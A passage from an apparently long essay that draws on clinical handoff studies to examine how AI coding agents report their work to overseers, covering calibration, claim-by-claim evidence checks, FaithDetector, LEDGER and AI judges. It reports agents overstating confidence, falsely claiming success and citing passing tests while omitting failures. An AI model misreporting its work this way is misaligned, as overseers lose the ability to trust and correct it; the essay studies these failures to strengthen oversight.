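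Pending tests are easy to miss without a rule. *Improving Compliance With Royal College of Surgeons Handover Standards* found that over 12 days, doctors did not document 75 significant or pending investigations at handover, most of them scans. In *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery*, though, only 10 percent of residents said that follow-up tasks were unclear at least some of the time. This is weak evidence that the tasks were clear, because the interns in Chicago also thought their handoffs had gone well.

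A similar rule for agents could require an open item whenever the transcript contains any of the following:

- a test that the agent started but never saw finish
- a required file that it did not open
- an error that it worked around without fixing
- a decision or approval that it is still waiting for.

Nobody has tested such a rule. Its advantage is that someone else could apply it to the transcript and see whether the agent had left anything out.

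### What covering doctors needed overnight

Recording the questions that come up after the sender has left can also help determine what to include. Fogerty, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2013) did this in *Effectiveness of Written Hospitalist Sign-outs in Answering Overnight Inquiries*, at Yale–New Haven Hospital, where the day team usually left before the night team arrived. Like the night team, an overseer may read a report after its sender has stopped working, although the overseer may be able to question the agent later.

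Over six days, the night doctors recorded 124 questions, most of them from nurses. Of these questions, 45 percent were about medications, 21 percent were about the plan of care, and 21 percent were about changes in the patient's condition. The doctors consulted the written handoff for 89 questions, but it was enough by itself for only 27.

The written handoffs usually described the patient without giving the night doctor anything to do. Half contained all four basics the researchers looked for: the diagnosis or symptoms, the hospital course, the current condition and an update within the past day. These were not significantly more likely to answer a question than the rest. For 72 percent of the patients, the handoff included neither tasks nor guidance on what might happen. The night doctors judged that the day team could have predicted 64 of the events behind the questions, but it had predicted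 only 17. Hindsight may have made some of these events look more predictable than they were.

The study can't show that adding tasks or guidance would have solved the problem. Only five handoffs had two or more such items, and three of those handoffs were sufficient. Handoffs with one item did worse than those with none, and no feature of the handoffs independently predicted success.

Fogerty, Rizzo and Horwitz (2013), in *Assessment of internal medicine trainee sign-out quality and utilization habits*, found a similar need among interns at two hospitals. Of 167 overnight questions, 25 percent were about orders and 20 percent about the plan of care. The interns used the spoken or written handoff to answer 56 percent of the questions. Day teams had anticipated 47 percent. They did worse later in the academic year, when the interns had more experience, so experience alone evidently didn't teach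 doctors to anticipate what their colleagues would need.

Both studies suggest that a report should help the reader make their next decision as well as describe the work. For a code change, the overseer may want to know whether it is safe to merge, what to do first and how to undo it. Developers could record the questions overseers ask after reading agents' reports, then add fields for the most common ones.

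Too many fields would cause a different problem. Doctors in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* wanted written handoffs only for patients who were "watchers", needed follow-up or had guidance for the night. One said that colleagues saw the form as "just another thing to check off" and often stopped updating it after the first day. Even if an agent keeps every field up to date, an overseer may get tired of reading them all. The agent's report should therefore put open items first and give each checked requirement a single line.

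## Stating uncertainty and what to do if the agent is wrong

When an agent is unsure, it should say which claim is doubtful, how to check it, and what to do if it is wrong. A percentage alone is less useful, because agents in most studies have overestimated their chances of success, often by 30 percentage points or more. I-PASS already has a place for what might go wrong and how to respond, though clinicians often leave it out.

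### Contingency plans at handoff

AHRQ divides this part of I-PASS into two instructions, "know what's going on" and "plan for what might happen". A usable plan includes the possible problem, the sign that it has begun and the action to take. For a patient with a stomach ulcer, it might read: "He could bleed again tonight. If he vomits blood or his blood pressure drops, give fluids and call the surgeon." If the plan leaves out the sign, the night doctor has to decide how much change calls for action in a patient they have never met.

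Clinicians in the focus groups for *Qualitative Study on Safe and Effective Handover Information* asked for plans in this "if-then" form. They had taken part in rapid response calls, in which a specialist team assesses a patient who is getting worse. They considered the plan most important when the patient stayed on the ward afterward, and most wanted the handover kept short.

Doctors include tasks in handoffs far more reliably than contingencies. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* (Osman, Hamed and colleagues, 2025) covers three rounds of observation at a hospital in Dongola, Sudan. Every handoff included a to-do list, but before training only 16 percent included a plan for what might happen. That rose to 35 percent after the first workshops and 98 percent after further training. At a hospital in Khartoum, Osman Ahmed and colleagues also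 found an action plan in every handoff, while situation awareness rose from 36 to 84 percent after training. Their observers recorded only whether a doctor mentioned each part, so a remark as vague as "keep an eye on him" could have counted.

Clinicians using the I-PASS handoff format sometimes leave out contingency plans. Chief residents observed 38 I-PASS handoffs for *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, and missing contingency planning was the most common lapse, in 12 of them. But contingency planning isn't always the most common omission. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) reports that 87 percent of handoffs at a pediatric program included contingency planning, later rising to 93 percent, while only 13 percent gave the illness severity.

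Some handoffs omit a plan because the patient doesn't need one, but that doesn't explain all the omissions. In the Geneva simulation by Huber and colleagues, the senior doctors included a plan for three cases, but only 27 to 36 percent of the handoffs for those cases included one.

### How clinicians convey doubt

Doctors often record no doubt about a diagnosis. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* examines working diagnoses at a British hospital. About half were a single diagnosis rather than several possibilities, and nearly three-quarters of those included no sign of uncertainty. Some of these cases were probably straightforward, so the figures don't measure how much doubt the doctors left out.

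When doctors express doubt, they often use words such as "probably", which different people use differently, as *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* points out. In *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students*, Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023) analyzed 6,358 passages from 87 final-year students' handovers of simulated patients. The students softened their statements about next steps more often than they strengthened them, and did the opposite with plain statements of fact.

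One student said the team should do an ultrasound of the heart "at some point later." The next doctor can't tell from this whether the test can wait or the student doubts that the patient needs it. Harendza and colleagues warn that a receiver who misses this kind of hint may make a treatment error, though they didn't test what receivers understood.

Similarly, when an agent writes "the fix should work," the overseer can't tell whether it ran a test that passed or didn't run anything.

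### What the transcript, a test and the overseer can settle

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to delete inactive accounts from a customer database. The agent could be unsure of three things, and each calls for a different response.

| What the agent may be unsure of | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it performed a step | Did it run the deletion on both copies of the database? | The transcript |
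| Whether the step worked | Are the accounts gone, and can the remaining customers still log in? | A test |
| Whether the result is what the overseer wanted | Does "inactive" mean 90 days without a login, or a year? | The overseer |

An agent rarely needs to report doubt about whether it performed a step, because it can look that up. If it doubts that a step worked, it should run a test or, if it can't, say which test to run. If it doubts that it understood the request, it should say how it interpreted the request and ask whether that is right, because no test of the database will show what the overseer meant by "inactive". If it has only guessed why a program crashed, it should say so and name an experiment that would confirm the cause.

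Agents report much more accurately when they can verify the result themselves. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents work on advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Their final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" agreed with an independent check in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. These cases include problems the agents solved, so the result isn't directly comparable with the rates of false claims among failed tasks.

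A test the agent wrote itself is a much weaker guide to what the overseer wanted. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extend a feature over several stages, and hidden tests stand in for the overseer's requirements. When an agent ended a stage with its own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. Comparing only attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9 percent passed the hidden tests when the agent's own tests had passed, and 47.9 percent did when they had failed. Even tests aimed at every listed criterion missed things the specification asked for.

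*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar problem across ten models. In 59 percent of the requests that coding agents failed, the tests the agent ran had all passed. Passing tests are therefore evidence only about what the tests cover, and the agent still needs to say separately how it interpreted the request.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 claims with 90 percent confidence, about 90 of them will be true.

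The Brier score measures the accuracy of such estimates. It is the average, across all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. An agent that says "50 percent" every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent makes five claims, and three turn out to be right. If it had given each claim a 90 percent chance of being right, its squared gap would be 0.01 for each right claim and 0.81 for each wrong one, so its score would be (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying "50 percent" every time. If it had given each claim 60 percent, the score would be 0.24.

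An agent that says "60 percent" about every claim is well calibrated here, but it doesn't help the overseer find the two wrong ones. If it had given 90 percent to the three right claims and 20 percent to the two wrong ones, its score would have been about 0.02. A separate measure, AUROC, shows how well the agent's estimates distinguish good work from bad. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

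The Brier score also gives an agent no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent can change only the second term, which is zero when c equals p. With p at 0.6 and c at 0.9, the formula gives 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, as before.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates before, during and after 100 difficult programming tasks. Each estimate came from a separate copy of the model that did the work. Before the task, the copy could read the code and the problem description. During the task, it saw the agent's progress at three points. Afterward, it saw the finished change but had read-only access so it couldn't see test results. In another condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before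 giving its final estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score after the task | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
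| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Someone who gave each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The models' own estimates scored worse, even when the models looked for bugs.

The growing doubt during the task carried little information about whether a run would succeed. Estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and for Opus 4.5 they fell slightly more in the successes. Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. AUROC after the task was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly lower than before it, though the differences could be due to chance.

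*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, so confidence does not fall in every model.

An agent's final estimate can be much more informative when the task is to find an answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The models succeeded 31 percent of the time. Their average confidence fell from 77 percent halfway through to 65 percent at the end, still more than double the success rate.

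The agents' final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues attribute the change to agents switching from one line of search to another, so early confidence often refers to a path that the agent later drops. Final confidence was 15 points higher than its average earlier in the run for correct answers and 6 points lower for wrong ones.

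The two studies' results probably differ because the models had different evidence at the end of the task. A research agent that finds a page matching every clue has good evidence for its answer, whereas a plausible change to a program can look much the same whether or not it works. The research agents were also judging work they had just done, unlike the reviewers in the programming study.

Kaddour and colleagues tested models that are about a year old. Newer models fail less often, so the same level of confidence might now be more accurate. But *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) still found that agents were overconfident on average when they predicted their own scores on long, specialized tasks. Giving them more information reduced the error.

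Training can also improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for accurate confidence at each step, scored against the eventual outcome with variants of the Brier score. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and an overseer with a finished report needs to know whether that particular attempt was good.

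### When doubt should trigger a check

A check is worthwhile when the probability of an error, multiplied by the time needed to repair a missed one, exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and repairing a missed error would take 300. The break-even probability of error is 10 / 300, or about 3.3 percent, so the overseer should skip the check only if the claim is at least 96.7 percent likely to be right.

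This calculation assumes that the check always finds the error and that finding it avoids the whole loss. If the check catches only half of all errors, its expected benefit is half as large and the threshold doubles to 6.7 percent. The agent can estimate how long a check takes and say why it has doubts, but it usually can't know how much harm a missed error would do, so the overseer has to supply that estimate.

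The rule fails when an overconfident agent gives too low a probability of error. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 percent on average. A 1 percent chance of error would make the expected loss 3 minutes, so a 10-minute check would seem wasteful. But the model failed 78 percent of the tasks, which makes the expected loss 234 minutes.

Milder overconfidence causes harm when checks take a long time. If the check took 90 minutes, the overseer would check only when the chance of error was above 30 percent. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate after the task implies a 27 percent chance of error, so the overseer would skip the check, although 65 percent of the attempts failed. Barkan and colleagues saw this pattern when the models chose whether to take on tasks where failure was costly. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, but they chose poorly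 because the estimates were too optimistic.

Overseers can partly correct for this by recording how often an agent's claims turn out to be wrong. If an agent has reported 98 percent confidence in 50 similar claims and five were wrong, the overseer should use 10 percent as the chance of error. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical adjustment of this kind almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's miscalibration. But the adjustment can't make the estimates better at distinguishing good work from bad. If a model gives both nearly the same estimate, the corrected figures will also be nearly the same, and the overseer will know how often to expect failure but not which work is likely to fail.

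A separate model can estimate confidence for the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a simple model that calculates confidence from features of an agent's whole run. This model outperformed other methods on eight benchmarks.

The overseer hardly needs a confidence estimate to decide whether to do a quick check on important work. A 10-minute check that could save 300 minutes saves time on average if the agent fails more than 3.3 percent of the time. Agents fail far more often than that in most of the studies described so far, so such a check is nearly always worth doing. Stated confidence matters more when the overseer can't check everything. In the research tasks, Li and colleagues found that a cutoff of 90 percent final confidence flagged 76 percent of the wrong answers, and 88 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong. An overseer with limited time could check the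 flagged answers first, though this would miss about a quarter of the wrong ones.

### Doubts that an overseer can use

An uncertainty field could easily fill up with caveats such as "This code may contain errors, so please review it carefully," which is true of every report and so gives the overseer no reason to treat one differently from another. Extra words can also crowd out useful information. In the Geneva simulation, the senior doctors considered more than 60 percent of what their colleagues passed on unnecessary, and the same handoffs left out almost half of the essential information.

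These are good reasons to exclude general caveats, but they don't apply to a doubt about a named claim that comes with a test. For the deleted accounts, the agent could write:

"I treated customers with no login for 90 days as inactive and deleted 412 accounts. You may have meant a longer period. You can check by looking through the attached list for customers who pay yearly. If you find any, you can restore them from the backup before Friday, when it expires."

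The overseer now has a question only they can answer, a sign to look for, an action and a deadline. In the study by Chang and colleagues, anticipatory guidance was also successfully communicated to incoming interns more often than plain facts were. This is a modest reason to prefer this form.

Twenty such entries would be as hard to use as a general caveat. The agent can use the checking rule to shorten the list, because a doubt belongs in the report only if it could change what the overseer does. If the agent can run the test with little effort, it should do so and report the result.

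Nobody has compared named doubts with general caveats in agents' reports. The closest evidence comes from the bug-hunting condition in the programming study. In one task, a one-line change failed even though an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new information out of its results, and gave the change a 25 percent chance.

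Looking for bugs lowered Gemini 3 Pro's and Opus 4.5's estimates more for failed changes than for successful ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by almost the same amount for both, so the reduction, like a general caveat, did little to show which changes had failed. The bug hunt cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

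An agent can list only the doubts it has, and the most damaging errors may be in claims it is sure of. A contingency plan can help with those errors too. The agent that reported a service as "deployed and healthy" had apparently not considered that the old version might still be running, but it could have written, "If the error comes back, check which version is running. If it is the old one, deploy again." An agent doesn't need to doubt its work to write that, so a report should include a plan for any claim that would cause serious problems if wrong, however confident the agent is.

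## Evidence for each claim, and checks that do not rely on the agent

An agent's report should point to a record for every important claim, and a person or program other than the agent should check that the record supports it. Hospitals show why the check is necessary, since staff regularly document steps that recordings don't show them taking. For agents, the most promising method so far is FaithDetector, an AI checker that compares a report with the session's records claim by claim. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported ones. The same model caught 60 percent when researchers simply asked it to find such claims.

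### Forms marked complete

The surgical safety checklist covers points that an operating team should go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the completed checklists for 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen with video of the same operations. On average, nurses ticked 89 percent of the 28 items, but the video showed the teams covering only 47 percent. In 43 operations, a nurse recorded that the team had introduced themselves, while the researchers saw this happen in three.

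Some of the gap comes from a strict scoring rule. An item counted as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage, so a team that silently checked the anesthesia machine got no credit. Teams also counted sponges and instruments in every operation, but often too early to qualify. The rule explains the gap at the last stage less well. Nurses recorded that stage in 42 operations and the researchers saw it in 36, so at least six records describe a stage the researchers did not see.

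This was a single operating room, but there is similar evidence from elsewhere. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a US hospital where reported compliance was 97.6 percent, but audio recordings showed that teams carried out the checklist precisely only 73.6 percent of the time. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 operating-room staff and found that teams often documented the checklist as complete when it wasn't.

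Doctors' notes have the same problem. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed nine emergency doctors through 180 visits for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019). The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. Observers confirmed 53.2 percent of the body-system examinations recorded in the notes (760 of 1,429). Audio recordings confirmed 38.5 percent of the recorded questions about symptoms. That figure counts the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have asked about all 14 body systems, and excluding the phrase raises it to 54.2 percent. Observers may also have missed some examinations.

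The doctors were much more reliable about the examinations that mattered most. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of the 55 documented abdominal or genitourinary examinations were unsupported, compared with 27 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations. Overseers can't count on agents to follow the same pattern, because the most common misreport Yang and colleagues found was about whether the task had succeeded.

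*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared the notes from 49 primary care visits with transcripts of the conversations. Nearly half of the notes referred to something the researchers couldn't find in the transcript, and they suspect that templates that insert ready-made text contributed. They also cite an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits. The doctors left out 455 findings and falsely documented 181.

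Notes from surgical ward rounds omit important points far more often than they misstate them. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (*Lost in transcription*, 2025) filmed 135 bedside discussions and identified 1,230 points that could seriously affect the patient if nobody wrote them down. The notes recorded 67.6 percent correctly, omitted 28.3 percent and contradicted 4.1 percent. In one case, a clinician said the team should take out the patient's urinary drain, but the plan in the notes was to leave the catheter and drain in.

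Recordings also miss things. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* cites a study in which video captured a median of only 48 percent of what an observer noted in a consultation. The exact size of the gaps in these clinical studies is therefore uncertain, but a reader could not have found the false entries in any of them by looking at the form alone.

### Matching a claim with its record

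To check an agent's report claim by claim, a reviewer goes through three steps:

1. Split the report into statements that could each be true or false. "The login fix is live and all tests pass" contains at least three: the login error is gone, the running version includes the fix, and the tests passed on that version.
2. Find the record for each statement, such as the output of a command, the changed lines of a file or the current state of a web page.
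3. Confirm that the record concerns the same object, the same version and the same conditions as the statement.

The third step is easy to skip because a record that almost fits looks convincing. In each of these cases from Yang and colleagues, the work was real but doesn't support the claim.

| What the agent claimed | What it had done | What didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| A fix was "already on that PR" | Pushed the fix to the pull request's branch | Version: the pull request had been closed and merged over an hour before the agent created the fix |
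| The reason for an error would now appear on a model's card in the app | Edited a list of models to show the reason | Object: the list was on the settings page, and separate code produced the card |
| "All tasks complete" for a change that should give every database table the same indexes | Passed two tests of the indexes | Conditions: if a table already had the new type of key, the program stopped before adding the indexes |

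A record of an edit also doesn't show that the edit had the intended effect. In another case, a server was failing because some database tables didn't exist. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was discarding every instruction it received because each one began with a comment. To support its claim, the agent needed a record showing that the tables existed or that the server had started without errors.

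If no record could settle a claim, the overseer should treat it as unchecked, neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Agents can make their claims easier to check. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent reporting a task as complete should name the object or version concerned, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) analyzes 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and identifies a tendency to put looking successful ahead of doing the work correctly. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper recommends tying status reports to command records, file changes and checks of the system's state.

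A reviewer who checks only the evidence an agent selects is still partly relying on the agent. The agent can cite a test that passed and leave out one that failed, or quote one line of a longer output, as the agent that reported "All clean" did. A citation helps the reviewer find the full record, but the reviewer still has to open it. Nobody has yet tested whether attaching evidence to claims changes what overseers accept.

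### How FaithDetector works

Checking six claims by hand is manageable, but few overseers will do it for every report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to automate the comparison, using the model GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the session's records up to that point. It doesn't see anything that happened later, such as a complaint from the user.
2. It picks out the checkable claims.
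3. It compares each claim with the records, guided by the researchers' eleven subtypes of misreport.
4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the passage, the evidence and its reasons.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the records freely but had no list of subtypes and no required answer format. The researchers scored both methods against their own annotations of the 2,356 claims.

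The two most important measures here are recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. The counts in this table are the whole numbers that fit the percentages Yang and colleagues published.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request to the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (recall) | 421 of 484 (86.98%) | 289 of 484 (59.71%) |
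| Flags that were right (precision) | 421 of 463 (90.93%) | 289 of 367 (78.75%) |
| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 63 of 1,893 (3.33%) | 195 of 1,989 (9.80%) |

FaithDetector therefore missed about a third as many unfaithful claims as the plain request and raised about half as many false alarms (42 instead of 78). In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch and the plain request didn't.

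FaithDetector raised one false alarm because it required too much evidence. An agent reported that installing some software packages had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and that installation normally creates the file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked whether the file existed.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test by the people who built the tool. They also wrote the annotations, which could miss the same errors the detector misses. The plain request had neither the list of subtypes nor the claim-by-claim procedure, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference. All the sessions came from public code repositories, so the tool may do better or worse on a company's private systems.

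FaithDetector also can't find undisclosed gaps, because it checks only the claims in a report. To find them, a reviewer has to start from the overseer's list of requirements and look for each one in the report.

Other claim checkers may raise many more false alarms. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested an AI agent on 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections, including claims about climate and science. The agent received a packet of evidence for each claim and had to decide whether the evidence supported it. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with contradicted, missing or mixed evidence, a recall of 88.5 percent, but it also sent back 295 of the 900 supported claims.

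Those false alarms would be a bigger problem in agents' reports, where bad claims are less common. About 61 percent of the claims in that test were bad, compared with about 20 percent in the FaithDetector test. If the fact-checking agent had the same error rates on 100 claims, 20 of them bad, it would correctly flag about 18 bad claims and wrongly flag about 26 good ones. An overseer who found that most flags were wrong might soon stop reading them.

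### LEDGER's links from claims to evidence

A detector's flag is itself a claim, so the overseer needs a way to see the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns a session's records into a map that a reviewer can follow backward from a conclusion. The system runs alongside the agent and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work.

LEDGER has three layers. The bottom layer holds the session's messages, tool calls and outputs, which ordinary software copies without interpreting. The middle layer groups these into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and gives files, tables and plots their own entries. The top layer groups the pieces into phases, such as inspecting data, making changes or checking the result.

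Labeled links connect the entries. "Produces" connects a command to the file it created, "checked by" connects a change to the test that examined it, and "supports" connects evidence to the claim it justifies. Three other labels mark what set the context for a step, what the step used and what influenced it. A reviewer can start with important claims that have no "supports" link and changed files that have no "checked by" link.

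In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. After its first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run. The map showed that the first run had covered the order of the points and that the later test covered the safeguard, so a reviewer could see what each result covered.

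In the other example, an agent analyzed air-quality measurements and described how pollution changes over a typical day. The reviewer could trace that finding to the plot and tables, then to the script that produced them. The script's first run had failed because of missing software, and the map linked that failure to the repair and the successful second run.

Kim and colleagues present these two examples but don't measure whether reviewers find more errors or finish sooner with LEDGER. In the upper layers, an AI model also decides which records belong together and which links to draw. It could link a claim to a test that doesn't support it, the same mistake that agents make in their reports. A reviewer who relied on the links alone would be trusting a second AI model instead of the first. The researchers therefore treat the map as a guide and keep the original records one click away.

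### AI judges and confident endings

A cheaper option is to show an AI model the whole session and ask whether the agent succeeded. Advani found that such judges are poor at recognizing false claims of success. He tested five models on customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, with five versions of the instructions. Some told the judge to use a checklist or go turn by turn, and others hid parts of the conversation.

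AUROC here measures how well the judges' suspicion scores separated false successes from real ones. The best judge scored 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best score, so a lack of information about the task doesn't explain why they did poorly.

The judges seem to have relied on how the agent ended the conversation. Words such as "successfully" made them more likely to consider a task complete, whatever had happened. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, every judge was more suspicious of the admitted failures, although the tasks had failed in both groups. The best result came from a judge that couldn't see the agent's closing message. Rewarding agents based on judges like these could discourage them from admitting failure.

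In AppWorld, where agents wrote a status instead of a closing message, the judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success. Advani told the judges that an agent that only reads data can't complete a task that requires changing it. The best score was still 0.54, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with this hint. The judges saw only failed runs, so they had to tell false successes from admitted failures. An overseer could do that by reading the status, so the tau2-bench results matter more in practice.

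Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on sessions with known outcomes, using counts of each session's words and word pairs. They scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that weren't in the training data. For AppWorld, he used the sequence of actions instead, and the classifiers scored as high as 0.95. A typical warning sign was an agent that looked up the same kind of data several times, changed nothing and reported success. One of these classifiers takes about a thousandth of a second per session, while an AI judge takes about four seconds.

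Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of sessions, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. This comparison exaggerates the classifier's lead because false successes seem to have been much more common in the judges' test. Nearly half of the sessions in that test were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent could have caught only about a fifth of them. The classifier's figures are consistent with a set in which about 7 percent were false successes, so flagging 10 percent could have caught them all. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still did clearly better on it, at 0.83 against 0.64.

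Half of the sessions that the classifier flagged were false alarms. It also learned the vocabulary of one kind of work, so scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each outcome from the new setting brought the scores back to around 0.8. A company with thousands of similar conversations a day could use such a classifier to decide which ones a person should read, but it would be much less useful to someone with a single report on an unusual task.

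The judges were all older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones may be harder to fool. A confident ending can also influence a judge much more when the judge is asked whether the whole task succeeded than when it is asked a narrower question. For example, the OverclaimBench judge only had to compare a report with a list of unopened files, and FaithDetector checks one claim against its records at a time.

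### How many claims to check

Overseers who don't have a detector might check a few claims at random. This works less well than it may seem. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, 2 of them false, and the overseer checks 5. The chance that neither false claim is among the 5 is

(15/20) × (14/19) = 0.553

so the overseer finds at least one false claim only 44.7 percent of the time. If only one claim is false, the chance of finding it is 25 percent. To have at least a 90 percent chance of finding one of two false claims, the overseer would have to check 14 of the 20.

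Checks should start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were false. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what someone accepts, merges, deploys or builds on. A wrong count in a summary may be harmless, but an overseer who wrongly believes a fix is already in the released version may stop looking for the fault. Random checks are still useful because, unlike selected checks, they can be used to estimate how often an agent's claims are wrong.

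A detector greatly improves the odds. If FaithDetector had an 86.98 percent chance of catching each of the two false claims, and the two chances were independent, it would catch at least one 98.3 percent of the time. But the claims it doesn't flag are not all true. If 3.33 percent of them are false, as in the test, then 20 unflagged claims contain

20 × 0.0333 = 0.67

false claims on average. If errors were spread at random, about half of all such reports would still contain at least one.

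Unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports. In the sample of 435 reports, 273 had none, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Reports with one or two can account for at most 148 of the 484 unfaithful claims in the detector test, so at least 336 must have come from the 57 reports with three or more, an average of about six each.

An average of 0.67 false claims per report can mean different things depending on how the false claims cluster. Across 30 reports with 20 unflagged claims each, it amounts to about 20 false claims. There could be one in each of 20 reports, or four in each of 5. In the second case, most reports are entirely accurate and a few are badly wrong, and an overseer can't tell from the average which kind they are reading.

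One confirmed error is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the report. Clustering also weakens the 98.3 percent estimate, because whatever made the detector miss one claim, such as a gap in the records, could make it miss the other. Yang and colleagues don't report how the 63 missed claims were distributed, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The 3.33 percent also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If half of an agent's claims were unfaithful and FaithDetector were just as accurate, almost 12 percent of the unflagged claims would be unfaithful. An overseer shouldn't apply the published figure to an agent or a type of work with a much worse record.

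### What records cannot settle

A record counts as independent evidence only if the agent can't alter it unnoticed. Systems such as *Soei* (2026) are designed to expose alterations by linking entries so that changing one breaks every later link.

Even a perfect record of the session doesn't show whether the work meets the overseer's need. If an agent groups a sales summary by order date but the finance team needs it by payment date, the summary is useless to them even if every claim in the report is true. Only someone who knows what the summary is for can find that problem, usually by using the summary on a real case.

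Trying the result can also expose errors that the records don't. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported changing code to fix an error in how an app displayed saved sessions. The user rebuilt the app, tried it with a new saved session and found that the display was still broken. This gave the agent a specific failure to investigate, which it couldn't have found by rereading its own report.

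## The reader's part: read-back, questions and attention

Read-back corrects misunderstandings but can't expose a false claim. To catch one, an overseer has to ask for something the report doesn't contain, such as a list of the files the agent never opened, and compare the answer with the transcript. A report's layout also affects how people review it. In one recent experiment, a new layout helped people find errors faster but didn't make their judgments meaningfully more accurate, and people who missed an error were more confident.

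### What read-back corrects

Read-back, the last part of I-PASS, has four steps:

1. The sender gives the message: "Give him fifteen milligrams at ten tonight."
2. The receiver restates it, including what they will do and when: "Fifty milligrams at ten."
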